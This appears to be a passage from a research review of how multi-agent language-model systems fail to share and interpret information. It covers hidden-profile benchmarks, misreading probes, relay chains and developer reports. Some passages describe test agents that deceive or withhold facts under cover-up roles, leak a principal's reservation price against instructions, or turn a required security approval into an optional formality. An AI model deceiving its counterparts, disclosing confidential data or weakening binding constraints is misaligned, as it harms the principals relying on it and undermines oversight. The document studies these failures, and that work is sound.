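Agents did question each other in other ways, such as recalculating figures and pointing out conflicts with their own evidence. Many also had little chance to re-fetch anything because they couldn't access the files in a colleague's container. Shekkizhar and colleagues don't give the number of runs in which such a check was possible, so the zero is hard to interpret as a measure of trust. It is consistent with their observation that agents checked when the procedure required it. In one software handoff, a required comparison revealed a large discrepancy in the first version of a model file. The release agent approved a later version only after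 two rounds with no discrepancy.

### Telling a mistake from a lie

An honest misreading and a deliberate evasion can produce the same message. In a shopping scenario, a customer's agent wanted eight tents. The merchant's agent, which was playing a cover-up role, replied that two were left on display and that the others had to wait for a restock, although the warehouse held 40. An agent that honestly took "available" to mean "on display in the shop" could have given an identical first answer.

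The shopper found a public dispatch board that listed the tents as due to leave the warehouse, told the merchant that its account was inconsistent, and asked how many were in stock. The merchant refused to disclose internal figures. Sellers often have good reason to refuse, so the refusal didn't settle the matter either. The shopper gave up and bought nothing.

Hedges are just as ambiguous. After a break-in, an incident commander with instructions to conceal the cause advised the forensics agent to "retain the possibility" that a suspicious network address was an artefact of the logging system. This would have been proper caution from an honest colleague, but the commander was withholding a deployment record that would have helped settle the question. The forensics agent kept the alternative open and left the name of the compromised service blank, and the two agents reported different origins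 for the incident.

Researchers can tell these cases apart because they wrote the private instructions and can inspect every container. They can see whether an agent had the fact, whether it had opened the file and whether its principal had told it to hide something. In ordinary use, neither side sees the other's logs. The shopper's principal would have only the messages, which could result from a misunderstanding, a faulty stock system or a lie.

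Agents should also sometimes withhold information. In one lease negotiation, a seller's agent confirmed the agreed terms in a message that included its principal's reservation price of $350,000, the figure at which the seller would walk away. Its instructions prohibited this, and Shekkizhar and colleagues count the disclosure as a failure even though the finished contract passed every check. MAST treats withheld information as a fault because each of its teams served a single principal. When agents serve different principals, a labeller needs to know whom an agent was supposed to serve to judge whether it was wrong to withhold information.

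None of the 20 failure modes is defined as a receiver understanding words differently from the sender. The mode for altered constraints may include such cases, for example if an agent took a renewal cap to cover only the first renewal and passed on a weaker limit. But the label would be the same if the agent had forgotten the cap. Like MAST, A2-Failures documents many ways in which needed information fails to arrive or has no effect, but it does not show how often agents misread each other.

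### What Anthropic and Cognition reported in 2025

Developers describe similar trouble inside a single company, where no agent has a reason to withhold information. In June 2025 Anthropic published *How we built our multi-agent research system*, about a product in which a lead agent splits a question among subagents that search in parallel. ZenML's *Building production multi agent research systems with Claude* recounts that early versions let the lead write short instructions, such as a request to research the semiconductor shortage. Without detailed descriptions, subagents repeated each other's work, left gaps or failed to find what they needed. The short request doesn't specify which years or industries to cover, or how the subagents should divide the work.

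Making a message longer is not enough to prevent misunderstanding. Teaching slides from UT Austin compare a vague request, which asks for whatever matters and tells the agent to be thorough, with a bounded one. The bounded request limits the search to official Anthropic sources on the measured costs of agent teams, asks for at most five claims, each with a supporting passage, and tells the agent to stop after three sources. Both requests are in plain English, but the bounded one leaves the receiving agent much less to guess.

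Anthropic also reported that its multi-agent system outperformed a single agent by 90.2 per cent on an internal test. Willison wrote that the post had ended his scepticism about multi-agent systems. The 90.2 per cent figure compares a whole team with one agent, so it doesn't show how much the better instructions contributed.

At almost the same time, Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued against building such teams. *Context Engineering* (2025) quotes his two principles: agents should share full traces, not just individual messages, and actions carry implicit decisions, which cause bad results when they conflict. Yan's example in *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025) is a copy of the game Flappy Bird, with one agent building the background and another drawing the bird. Both follow their instructions, but the background resembles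 a Mario game and the bird looks like it belongs to a different game. The instructions left the style open, and each agent chose one without telling the other.

Yan also described code editors in which a strong model writes an edit in plain language and a smaller, faster model applies it. Yan attributed many of the wrong edits that users complain about to the strong model leaving out a detail or being too vague. This setup comes close to testing a natural-language handoff on its own, but the smaller model may also misapply a good instruction, and user complaints aren't enough to tell which model caused an error.

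Accounts like these are good evidence that a failure occurs in real products. Two companies with different products both traced their problems to information their agents had not been given. They may have made opposite recommendations because their agents do different work. Research subagents mostly read, so a conflicting assumption wastes some effort, whereas coding agents that write to the same program can break it.

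The accounts do not show how common the failure is or how much of it better instructions would prevent. Neither company published a count of failed handoffs or a trial that gave the same agents short and detailed versions of one task. Both also had products to sell, and Cognition's was then built around a single agent. Yan's remedy of sharing full traces also has limits. Agents inside one company can share them only until their context windows fill up, and a law firm's agent cannot give its privileged files to the other side.

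### What has changed since

By April 2026 Cognition had partly reversed its position. It now endorses a narrower class of multi-agent system, in which extra agents contribute advice or analysis but only one agent at a time changes the code. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) describes a reviewing agent that finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes Devin proposes, 58 per cent of them severe. Cognition gives the reviewer none of the coding agent's context. A reviewer that hasn't seen the instructions can question an insecure design that the user asked for, and its context window isn't full of hours of earlier work. This qualifies Yan's first principle, because here an agent did better with less shared context. The coding agent still has to check the reviewer's findings against what the user wants and discard any findings that don't apply.

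Another arrangement let a small, cheap model consult a stronger one. According to ZenML, the small model was poor at judging when and what to ask. Cognition had more success when it gave the stronger model the small model's whole context and encouraged broad questions, such as what to do next. It also found that the stronger model tended to speculate about files the small model had never opened, when the useful reply was to tell it to open the file and ask again. Specialists in the legal scenarios made much the same mistake when they answered from the lead's assumptions.

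Cognition's *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026) describes a coordinator that delegates larger jobs to other Devins, each on its own virtual machine. The coordinator can send them corrections as they work and read their full traces, so it depends less on their summaries. Cognition has also tried letting any Devin message any other. Latent Space's *The Age of Async Agents*, a podcast interview with Yan and another developer, describes the result as "a really chaotic world", and most practical use still involves one manager with isolated workers.

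Anthropic has since experimented with swarms of agents that search software for security flaws. In the core parts of the code, a coordinating swarm and a set of independent agents used similar amounts of text per flaw found, and the two methods found only 12 flaws in common. Misunderstanding could do little damage in this task, because an agent that missed a bug didn't spoil the other agents' work. Anthropic expects specialised, coordinating agents to prevail in future.

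Cognition's remaining problems are mostly about communication. According to ZenML's account, they include how a worker should pass on a discovery that changes other workers' tasks, and how to transfer context without overwhelming the receiver. One reason for optimism given on the podcast is that newer models point out people's mistakes, so two agents that have seen different information might argue their way to the right answer. The shopper in the tent scenario, which ran on GPT-5.6, used good evidence to argue its case but still accepted that there were no tents to buy.

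## Experiments that split the needed facts between agents

In Shekkizhar and colleagues' legal scenarios, a lead agent could often write a good memo from its own files, so a high score did not prove that the team had pooled what it knew. A design from social psychology, the hidden profile, avoids this problem. The facts that all group members share favour a wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by combining facts that members hold individually.

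### A mock election

The design goes back to Stasser and Titus's *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). They asked groups of four students to choose among three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A's profile had eight positive items, four neutral and four negative. The other two candidates had four positive items each. In some groups, every student read the complete profiles. In the others, each student read all of A's negative items but only two of the positive ones, and no two students got the same pair. Together, the four students could still have reconstructed A's full profile.

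Candidate A was the choice of 83 per cent of the groups with complete profiles but 18 per cent of those with split profiles, although the researchers had warned everyone that other members might have different information. In one version, the split made candidate B look best, and discussion raised B's support from 61 to 75 per cent.

Stasser and Titus explain this as a sampling problem. People mention only some of what they know, and a fact that four people hold has four chances to come up. If each person has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any given fact, a fact that one person holds comes up 30 per cent of the time, while a fact that all four hold comes up about 76 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). People also tend to argue for the candidate they already prefer, which favours the early leader. The students could therefore have chosen the wrong candidate even if they understood every sentence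 they heard.

### HiddenBench

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, adapted the design for language models. Their benchmark, HiddenBench, has 65 tasks. In one, four agents must decide whether to evacuate a group of people across a bridge to West City, through a tunnel to East Town, or to North Hill. All four know that the hotels in West City have supplies, that East Town offers shelter and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't. The first knows that the river is just below the bridge, the second that a dam upstream is about to release water, the third that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a massive fire is blocking the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves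 the driveway up North Hill. None of the four facts settles much alone, and nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the tasks. Li and colleagues kept a task only if GPT-4.1 agents usually solved it when given all the facts and rarely solved it when the facts were split between them and they had not yet talked. If agents running a capable model still fail after discussion, they have therefore probably failed to pool the facts.

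Li and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. When the facts were split between agents, groups chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7 per cent for single agents with all the facts. Better individual reasoning did not reliably help, and versions of GPT-5 did little better in groups than the smaller GPT-4.1-Mini.

The gap persists in newer models. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models that take turns in a fixed order, and *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026) tested three, including a recent DeepSeek model.

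| Group | Split facts, after discussion | All facts, no discussion | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (three tasks) | 38.5% | 60.4% | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1 (three tasks) | 23.3% | 73.3% | Li and colleagues |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, the best of the 15 | 67.1% | 98.1% | Li and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 43.1% | 95.4% | Babu and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24.6% | 89.7% | Imel and colleagues |

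People also lose accuracy when the facts are split between them, but GPT-4.1 lost more than twice as many percentage points on the same three tasks. The table includes none of the strongest models of late 2026, so the size of the gap in the best current systems is uncertain.

### Where the facts go missing

On 18 of the tasks, Li and colleagues tested whether agents fail to share facts or fail to use them. In ordinary discussion, GPT-4.1 groups scored 3.7 per cent and Gemini-2.5-Flash groups 17.3 per cent. When the researchers appended everything each agent knew to its first message, the scores rose to 92.6 and 98.2 per cent, so the agents could evidently use the facts once they had them. Adding a "secretary" that summarised each round, but could not supply facts that no agent had mentioned, helped much less, with scores of 24.1 and 71.3 per cent.

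On three tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information raised their accuracy to 46.7 per cent, compared with 73.3 per cent when they had all the facts. A fixed procedure worked better. For two rounds, each agent stated one or two facts relevant to the decision and a reason why the current favourite might be wrong. After these rounds, each agent summed up the evidence and voted. With this procedure, GPT-4.1 reached 80 per cent on the 18 tasks, and two Gemini models reached 73 and 74 per cent. The agents still wrote in free English, so changing what they had to disclose and when was enough to produce most of the improvement.

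Babu and colleagues automated the same idea. Their controller tracks how far the agents disagree and whether recent messages added anything new, then picks an agent and prompts it to challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement or share a new fact. The best version averaged 83 per cent across the 12 models, against 26 per cent for fixed turns. However, the two sets of scores may not cover the same tasks, because the scores without the controller fit three runs of all 65 tasks, while every score with it is a multiple of one forty-fifth.

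Bringing out rare facts also helps unusually much on HiddenBench. Imel and colleagues gave a small Qwen model only the private facts from each task, and it scored 91.3 per cent, well above its score with all the facts. With only the shared facts it scored 5.6 per cent. The shared facts in these tasks mislead and the private ones help, but in a real team the rare fact may be the misleading one. Imel and colleagues therefore built a second benchmark, CrossProfile, which keeps the wording of the facts fixed and varies who holds them. On CrossProfile, a memory that kept the rarest facts did no better on average than one that kept facts at random. A procedure that does well on HiddenBench may therefore help less in ordinary work.

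Imel and colleagues also searched DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's discussions for the private facts and found only 1.7 per cent of them stated in full. The search matched strings of text and could miss a paraphrase, so the agents may have shared more than that. Still, a copy of the model that saw only the question and the options chose correctly 35.9 per cent of the time, while a copy that read the whole discussion did so only 25.6 per cent of the time, presumably because the agents had mostly repeated the misleading facts they all knew.

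A group can also lose facts and still answer correctly, so accuracy on one question understates how much information it has lost. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) divided medical case notes among GPT-4o agents, then scored both the group's answer to a question and its reconstruction of the full notes. Even when every note was reliable, dividing the notes lowered the reconstruction score by about 34 per cent. Accuracy fell by only 7 per cent on one set of cases and 12 per cent on another, because each question drew on just part of the notes. The missing facts would matter if another agent later used the group's record to answer a different question.

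### Two honest reports that lose the answer

More communication between agents does not help if it is the wrong kind. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) divides the problem into three requirements. Sufficiency means that the agents' form of message preserves the information the joint decision needs. Selection means that the agents identify and send the relevant evidence. Utilisation means that the receiver uses that evidence correctly.

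Their simplest example of insufficiency involves a customer's order for a connector that comes in two types. One agent knows which type the customer ordered, and another knows which type was delivered. The two types are equally likely, and the order and delivery are independent. If someone asks either agent for the probability that the delivery matches the order, the correct answer is 50 per cent, because neither agent knows what the other knows. Both answers are honest and clear, but nobody could tell from them whether the delivery matches the order. If the agents had named the connector types instead, anyone could have seen whether they matched.

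Chu and Shen measure this loss with information theory. Let Y be the outcome (match or no match), U all the agents' private evidence and S whatever everyone already knows. Let P* be the list of probabilities that the agents would report if each reasoned perfectly from S and its own evidence. The conditional entropy H(Y | S, U) is the uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows S and U. The reporting loss is the extra uncertainty that remains when the decision-maker receives the probabilities instead of the evidence:

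Δ = H(Y | S, P*) − H(Y | S, U) = I(Y; U | S, P*)

The last term is the conditional mutual information between Y and U, which measures how much more the evidence could tell someone about the outcome if they already had S and the reports. The two expressions are equal because P* follows from S and U, so the reports add nothing for someone who has both. In the connector example, the reports leave log 2 of uncertainty (about 0.693 nats, or one bit) and the evidence leaves none, so the loss is one bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no question.

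Sometimes agents lose nothing by sharing only their probabilities. Suppose three agents each read a different sensor on a machine that may be faulty, and the sensors err independently given the machine's true state. Each agent's probability then preserves everything relevant in its reading. Adding the agents' log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), combines their probabilities but counts the shared evidence S three times, because all three agents used it. Subtracting twice the log-odds based on S alone corrects this. Probabilities are enough here because each reading is informative by itself, whereas the private facts in the connector and evacuation examples become decisive only in combination.

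Chu and Shen tested this on a harder version of the connector task, in which the product's capacity and temperature rating also had to meet the order's requirements. Each of their three models judged 44 of 60 cases correctly with combined probabilities, and all 60 when a fixed rule forwarded the specifications themselves. Two of the models had reported exactly the right probabilities, so all their errors came from the form of the message. In another task, which varied the loss across nine settings, the larger Qwen model's measured penalty stayed within 0.020 nats of the theoretical value.

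A structured message with a mandatory confidence field would fail in the same way as an English sentence that gives the probability. Replacing the number with a word such as "likely" could make the problem worse if models interpret the word as different probabilities.

### Asking first

In Chu and Shen's lookup example, one agent has a manual that lists 64 error codes and whether each one calls for service. Another agent has the code the machine is showing. If the agent with the manual has to write first, it can't pick out the relevant entry, so it must send a yes or no for every code, which takes about 64 bits. If the other agent writes first, it needs 6 bits to name one of 64 codes (2⁶ = 64) and the reply needs 1 bit, for a total of 7 bits.

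Chu and Shen ran this test on 100 manuals, half with 16 entries and half with 64, and limited the messages to 64 tokens in total. When the code's holder wrote first, both Qwen models answered all 100 cases correctly. When the manual's holder had to send entries without knowing the code, they answered 74 correctly. That figure overstates how well the messages worked, because only seven entries fitted into the message. The needed entry was among them in 29 cases, and the readers had to guess in the rest. When everyone knew the code from the start, both methods scored 100.

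A more compact notation removed the advantage of asking. Hexadecimal, in which each character stands for four yes-or-no entries, fitted a whole 64-entry manual and the code into about 30 tokens. The larger Qwen model then answered all 50 sampled cases correctly with either method. Asking also took three model calls instead of one, and the larger Qwen model processed about two and a half times as much text in total.

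Receiving all the information was not always enough for the reader to answer correctly. Chu and Shen extended the manual to 1,024 entries and raised the limit to fit the full table. The larger Qwen model still answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly, while asking first gave 25 of 25. When they reran the same prompts with eight times as much room for the reader to reason, it answered all 25 correctly. The reader had needed more steps to find its place in a long row of characters.

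The experiment's rules required the agent with the code to write first, so no agent had to realise that a question was needed. The experiment therefore did not test whether agents ask useful questions unprompted, which is left to trials of clarifying questions as a remedy for misunderstanding.

### Deciding whether to send anything

That choice comes before any choice of words. *Communication Boundary Failures in Multi-Agent Language Models*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), treats it as a decision among three options: act alone, yield, or send a particular piece of information to a particular agent. The decision can be wrong even if the resulting message is fluent and valid in format. The paper defines five ways in which this happens:

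- **Relevance–value confusion.** The agent judges a message by whether it concerns the receiver's task, when what matters is whether it would improve the result.
- **Generic-informativeness false negatives.** The agent rejects a message that seems uninformative in general but would have changed this decision.
- **Proposal or shortlist loss.** The useful message is never among the candidates that the agent considers.
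- **Context aliasing.** Two situations that call for different decisions look the same from the agent's local context.
- **Wording leakage.** Two wordings that software parses as the same record nevertheless lead to different behaviour.

The paper illustrates each failure with a minimal artificial case, which shows that the failures are possible but not how common they are. CrossProfile offers separate evidence for the confusion of relevance with value. In one of its tasks, a hospital is choosing a scanner supplier. One supplier has passed every electrical safety inspection but took nine days to answer urgent repair calls. Both facts are relevant, and an agent that passes on only the favourable one has said nothing false. In the hidden-profile version of these tasks, Imel and colleagues found that a memory putting relevant facts first scored 20 to 32 percentage points lower than one putting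 rare facts first, because the misleading facts were also relevant.

Four of the five failures can keep a useful message from being sent. In the fifth, wording leakage, the message arrives but its phrasing changes what happens next. To address these failures, the paper proposes choosing what to send by its expected value and cost, passing it on in one standard form, and auditing the records for changes caused by wording.

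### Which failures are omissions and which are misreadings

Most of the failures in these experiments are omissions. This is especially clear in Chu and Shen's audit of which facts reached the final reader. When agents took turns to discuss the connector orders, the two Qwen models made 17 errors in total. In every one, the reader lacked a needed fact, and the same model answered correctly when it had all of them. The first speaker's guidance partly explains the omissions, because it suggested sending at most two facts when three were relevant. In the lookup task, a smaller model from Google's Gemma family failed to deliver the code in 32 of 50 exchanges, so asking first gave it no advantage. It answered correctly whenever both the code and the right entry arrived.

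An omission can do more damage if the receiver doesn't notice it. The smaller Qwen model made 18 errors in the lookup tests where the agents wrote in turn, all in cases where the code never reached the reader. In 17 of these, the reader reported no doubt, giving a probability of 0 or 1. It could have noticed that nobody had told it which code to look up, so the failure involves the reader as well as the sender.

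The reader answered 22 of 25 questions correctly, and its three errors were failures of utilisation. More room to reason fixed them without any change to the message, which suggests that the reader had understood its task but made mistakes in carrying it out.

The closest case to a misreading comes from CrossProfile. Imel and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash every fact, each with a label listing the agents that had stated it. In the hidden-profile version, the model chose correctly 72.8 per cent of the time with the labels and 97.2 per cent without them. The labels were accurate, but the model seems to have treated four names as four independent sources, when the researchers had given all four agents the same fact. The case is also partly an omission, because the labels omitted how the agents got their facts, and a reader who knew that would not draw the same inference.

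These experiments put a rough upper limit on how often misreading caused failure in one setting. When Li and colleagues forced agents to disclose everything, GPT-4.1 groups failed in 7.4 per cent of runs and Gemini-2.5-Flash groups in 1.8 per cent, so misread facts can't have caused more failures than that in those runs. But each group consisted of copies of one model, and the facts were short, plain statements that the researchers supplied. Babu and colleagues also tried groups in which every agent was a different model, and their controller still worked, which is mild evidence that different models can use one another's English.

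Chu and Shen's tests cannot show much about wording. Their agents only chose which facts to send, and software copied each one into a fixed form such as "E017=1", so no sender could phrase a fact badly. The messages were also synthetic, and the models were small or mid-sized (at most 27 billion parameters). HiddenBench lets agents write freely but scores only their choices. If one agent reported that the river was "just below the bridge" and another took this to mean the bridge was safe, the benchmark would record only a vote for West City.

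## Experiments that send the same message to different models

To measure misreading separately from poor execution, Yang and colleagues gave five models the same messages. They wanted to estimate what they call prospective interpretation risk, the probability that a given receiver reconstructs a task other than the one the sender intended:

risk = P(inferred task ≠ intended task | message, intended task, context, receiver)

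"Prospective" means the sender estimates the risk before sending the message. The definition includes the receiver because the same message can be safe with one model and risky with another. In the paper's invented example, a hospital system sends "prioritise urgent cases", and one model interprets "urgent" as referring to severe symptoms while another interprets it as referring to time limits. Even a message that looks clear can be very risky, and an ambiguous one carries little risk if the receiver always interprets it as the sender meant.

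### How the probe works

The messages were 6,629 factual questions from six public collections, all put into the same template. Yang and colleagues prepared three options for each question. One described the intended task, such as naming the person the question asks about. Another described a contrast task, a similar but different task such as giving that person's category. The third was "none of these".

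The receiver read the message and picked the option that matched it best. Yang and colleagues repeated this six times for each message and receiver, each time in a separate call with new wording and the options in random order. The misreading score is the share of wrong picks, counting "none of these" as wrong. In another call, the receiver answered the question without seeing any options, and software checked whether its response contained an accepted form of the correct answer.

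The receivers misread 4.4 per cent of the time overall, ranging from 1.7 per cent for Qwen3.6 to 10.7 per cent for Nemotron. Within each collection of questions, the worst model misread between 4 and 13 times as often as the best. Nemotron was the worst on every collection, and the best was Qwen3.6 on four, gpt-oss on one and Mistral on one.

Much of Nemotron's score comes from the format of the test. The model tended to avoid the last option, so it made many more errors when that option was correct.

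| Receiver | Misreading, all probes | Intended task listed last | Intended task listed first or second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 35B | 1.74% | 2.33% | 1.45% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 2.22% | 2.57% | 2.04% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.33% | 1.63% | 2.68% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 5.16% | 4.45% | 5.50% |
| Nemotron-3 Nano 30B | 10.72% | 24.49% | 3.83% |

Without the probes that list the intended task last, Mistral becomes the worst model overall at reading the message, and the gap between best and worst shrinks from 6.2-fold to 3.8-fold. The models still differ clearly on the same English sentence, though they nearly always read it correctly.

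### Why success scores hide misreading

Receivers still passed the answer check in 32 per cent of the cases they misread, so a developer who looks only at answers would count those cases as successes. The other misreadings are hard to find among ordinary failures. Receivers failed the answer check 59.5 per cent of the time, and in about 19 out of 20 failures they had identified the task correctly but didn't know the answer or gave it in a form the software rejected.

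A receiver can misread the task and still pass because the software only looks for a name, and a reply that explains what kind of person someone is may well mention who it is. Another possible explanation is that the probe and the answer come from separate calls, so a model that picks the wrong option in the probe may still understand the question when it answers. Receivers passed 32 per cent of the time after a misreading and, from the paper's totals, about 41 per cent of the time after a correct reading. On FreebaseQA, the easiest collection, they passed about 72 and 76 per cent of the time. These gaps should have been larger if the receivers had really attempted a different task.

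Yang and colleagues take the weak link as evidence that misreading and poor execution are separate problems. But the link would also be weak if many of the wrong picks were slips in answering a multiple-choice question, and Nemotron's trouble with the last option shows that some of them were.

The design could also miss misreadings, because each message came with one contrast task and a receiver that misunderstood in some other way could show it only by choosing "none of these". No agent wrote the messages, and a one-line trivia question offers far fewer chances for misreading than a page of instructions with intermediate results. The five receivers are open-weight models much less capable than the strongest systems of late 2026. The 4.4 per cent rate is therefore a poor guide to the rate in working agent teams, which could be higher or lower. The comparison between models is more reliable,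 because every model received the same messages and the same options.

### One repair that helped every model

A sender cannot easily tell by proofreading which messages are likely to be misread. Yang and colleagues asked a strong language model whether each message could be read in materially different ways, and its ratings predicted which messages the receivers misread only slightly better than chance (0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A predictor trained on the receivers' past behaviour scored 0.73.

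They then used that kind of data to rewrite messages. From 600 training questions, they learned which features of a message were associated with misreading for each model. For 1,579 new questions, they told a rewriting model which of these features to remove, and a separate check rejected any rewrite that changed the task. The misreading rate fell from 4.16 to 2.31 per cent. Simply asking for clearer wording reduced the rate only to 3.85 per cent, and three of the five models did slightly worse.

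Nearly all the benefit came from adding an English sentence that stated the expected output, such as "Give the name of the Italian fashion designer." The model kept the question and added such a sentence in 97 per cent of the guided rewrites. All five receivers improved, Nemotron the most (from 8.73 to 3.76 per cent). Under the earlier distinction between thin and misread messages, much of what the probe measured was thinness, which the added sentence removed.

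The added line was bound to make the probe easier, because it states exactly the distinction that the probe's options test. The share of wrong answers fell only from 59.3 to 58.3 per cent.

Telling the system which model would receive the message made almost no difference: misreading was 2.30 per cent instead of 2.31. Yang and colleagues prove a general result that explains why. Let L(m, r) be the expected loss from sending message m to receiver r. The value of knowing the receiver is

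min over m of E[L(m, r)] − E[min over m of L(m, r)]

The left-hand term is the loss when the sender uses the best single message for everyone, and the right-hand term is the loss when the sender can choose the best message for each receiver. Suppose there are two equally likely receivers. The first misreads message A 8 per cent of the time and message B 4 per cent, while the second misreads A 2 per cent of the time and B 1 per cent. The first receiver's error rates are four times the second's, but B is better for both, so the sender gains nothing by knowing which one will receive the message. If the second receiver instead misread B 6 per cent of the time, either message alone would average 5 per cent, but a sender who knew the receiver could lower the average to 3 per cent by sending B to the first and A to the second. In the experiment, an unstated output was the biggest risk for all five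 models, so the same repair suited them all.

An earlier version of the repair lowered misreading across the five models as a whole, but on questions that asked for a value, it raised gpt-oss's misreading 2.65 points above the rate for the original messages. This version led the rewriting model to copy words such as "kind" and "attribute" into some messages, and gpt-oss took them literally.

### Ten handoffs in a row

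Even a low misreading rate can affect many long chains. If each handoff independently has the same probability p of a misreading, a chain of n handoffs contains at least one misreading with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With ten handoffs, about 35 per cent of chains would contain a misreading at the original rate (1 − 0.9584¹⁰) and about 21 per cent at the repaired rate (1 − 0.9769¹⁰). Qwen3.6's overall rate of 1.7 per cent would give 16 per cent, and Nemotron's 10.7 per cent would give 68 per cent.

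These figures illustrate the arithmetic and don't forecast how real teams will perform. They are subject to all the doubts about the probe, and a chain that contains a misreading may still produce a good result. The assumption that misreadings are independent is also doubtful. If one awkward phrase is passed down the chain, or a model that often misreads appears several times, misreadings will cluster in some chains and more of the others will have none.

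### What gets lost when models relay a message

Researchers have tested chains of models with versions of the children's game of telephone, in which each player passes on what the last one said. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) used the game to look for "attractors", stable forms that different starting texts drift towards as models retell them.

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models with 7 to 9 billion parameters translate short English documents into another language and back 100 times. One news item translated through Thai was originally about a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs wrecked a car worth £50,000. In the final version, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after a rock caused an explosion. Translation chains through French, German or Dutch kept far more of the facts.

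Mohamed and colleagues also mixed models within a chain. When the models rephrased English text, mixed chains lost more than single-model chains. In translation, mixing Llama and Mistral did more damage than either model alone with French, but with Thai the damage was between the two. This is only weak evidence that models misread one another, because a weaker model adds its own errors wherever it is in the chain.

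*Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary use by agent teams than translating a message 100 times. Each brief contained twelve facts, such as who owned a job, a deadline and a forbidden step. Six model calls rewrote the whole brief one after another, each seeing only the previous version, and a separate grader answered twelve questions from the final version. With a fairly strong DeepSeek model, at least 97.3 per cent of the facts survived all six rewrites in each of five formats. With a Qwen model of only 1.5 billion parameters, between 61 and 82 per cent survived.

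The strong model's loss was small, and nearly all of it came in the first rewrite. The ten-handoff calculation assumes a new and equal risk at every step, so it would describe these chains badly. However, Zeng measured whether facts survived copying, which is little evidence of whether a receiver would act on them as the sender meant.

English did well in this comparison when Zeng told relays to write in ordinary prose, convey every fact and keep names, numbers and codes word for word. With this instruction, the strong model lost no facts. With JSON, a format with labelled fields, it kept 99.8 per cent and used about a third more text. The weak model also kept the most facts with the careful prose. It lost a fifth of them when it first put them into JSON, but only about five more percentage points over the next five rewrites, against 14.5 for the careful prose, so JSON might keep more in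 a longer chain. Mistakes persisted in every format. When Zeng replaced a person's name with a wrong one after the third rewrite, the wrong name reached the end in 83 to 100 per cent of chains, depending on the format.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) warns that telling agents to relay a message "as accurately as possible" can make chains look more faithful than they are in practice, and compares this with simply telling them to relay the message. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), Ghafouri and Ferrara asked each of 100 successive Gemini 3.0 Flash calls to share "the important parts" of a text. Of 26 details in an invented news article, 8.8 survived on average. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps, after which the text was fairly stable. Names and places tended to last, while hedges, quotations and attributions vanished. Some of this loss occurred because the instruction asked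 for a selection, but a later reader cannot tell what earlier models left out. People who read texts from the end of such chains rated them as more credible than the originals, and remembered fewer of the facts.

Expressions of uncertainty are especially easy to distort. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) had models repeatedly rewrite their own text and measured changes in how certain it sounded. In medical text, one Claude 4.5 model's distortion rate rose from 20 per cent after one rewrite to 40 per cent after five. In another collection, most of the distortion came in the first rewrite. Mohamed and colleagues had reduced factual losses by lowering the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. Removing chance altogether did not eliminate the distortion of certainty. Even when a hedge is preserved, the next model may interpret it differently.

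### Summaries of summaries

In ordinary work, agents also have to hand over things they are still working out. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one, the player has to work out from four lamps how to set two dials, and which buttons to press in what order. Either one agent played eight rounds and remembered everything, or a chain of eight agents played one round each, with each leaving a note of at most 300 characters for the next. All six models learned less in the chain. After eight rounds, the chain had typically reached the score that the single agent reached after about four.

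Liu then changed one thing at a time. These are the average scores out of 5 for one of the stronger models, GPT-6.1 Sol, in rounds five to eight of the ten games where its chain lost most:

| Arrangement | Score |
|---|---|
| Each agent gets a note, written from the previous note and one round | 1.65 |
| Each agent gets a note, written from the full record of all rounds so far | 3.47 |
| Each agent gets the full record and no note | 4.29 |
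| One agent plays every round and remembers them all | 4.24 |

A new agent with the full record did as well as the original agent, so changing agents caused no loss by itself. Shortening the record to 300 characters lowered the score by 0.82 points. Writing each note from the previous note instead of the full record lowered it by another 1.82, or 70 per cent of the total loss. Liu picked these games because the loss was largest there, so they probably overstate the benefit of letting the writer see the full record. Across all 56 games, doing so recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points lost.

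Telling the writer to revise the old note, or to list what it had confirmed and ruled out, helped little. No single round could reveal the missing rules. An agent that saw half the evidence for a rule left it out of the note because nothing yet showed that it mattered, so the next agent could not combine the two halves.

Liu's games are also a good test of English as a medium. For every game, the designer wrote a note of at most 300 characters that stated all the rules. Given these notes, the six models averaged between 4.61 and 4.99 out of 5, so different models understood the same complete message well enough to act on it. However, several notes failed a trial with one of the models until the designer reworded them, even though they stated every rule.

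### When a requirement becomes a remark

An agent that relays a message can leave out a limit. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of an advert that calls a product "beach-ready" when it is waterproof only in pools. The agent can also keep the limit but no longer present it as binding. In an example from *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer finds that a document needs security approval before anyone sends it outside the company, and that the approval is missing. The handoff calls the approval a formality to complete afterwards. The next agent acknowledges the gap and asks to send the document.

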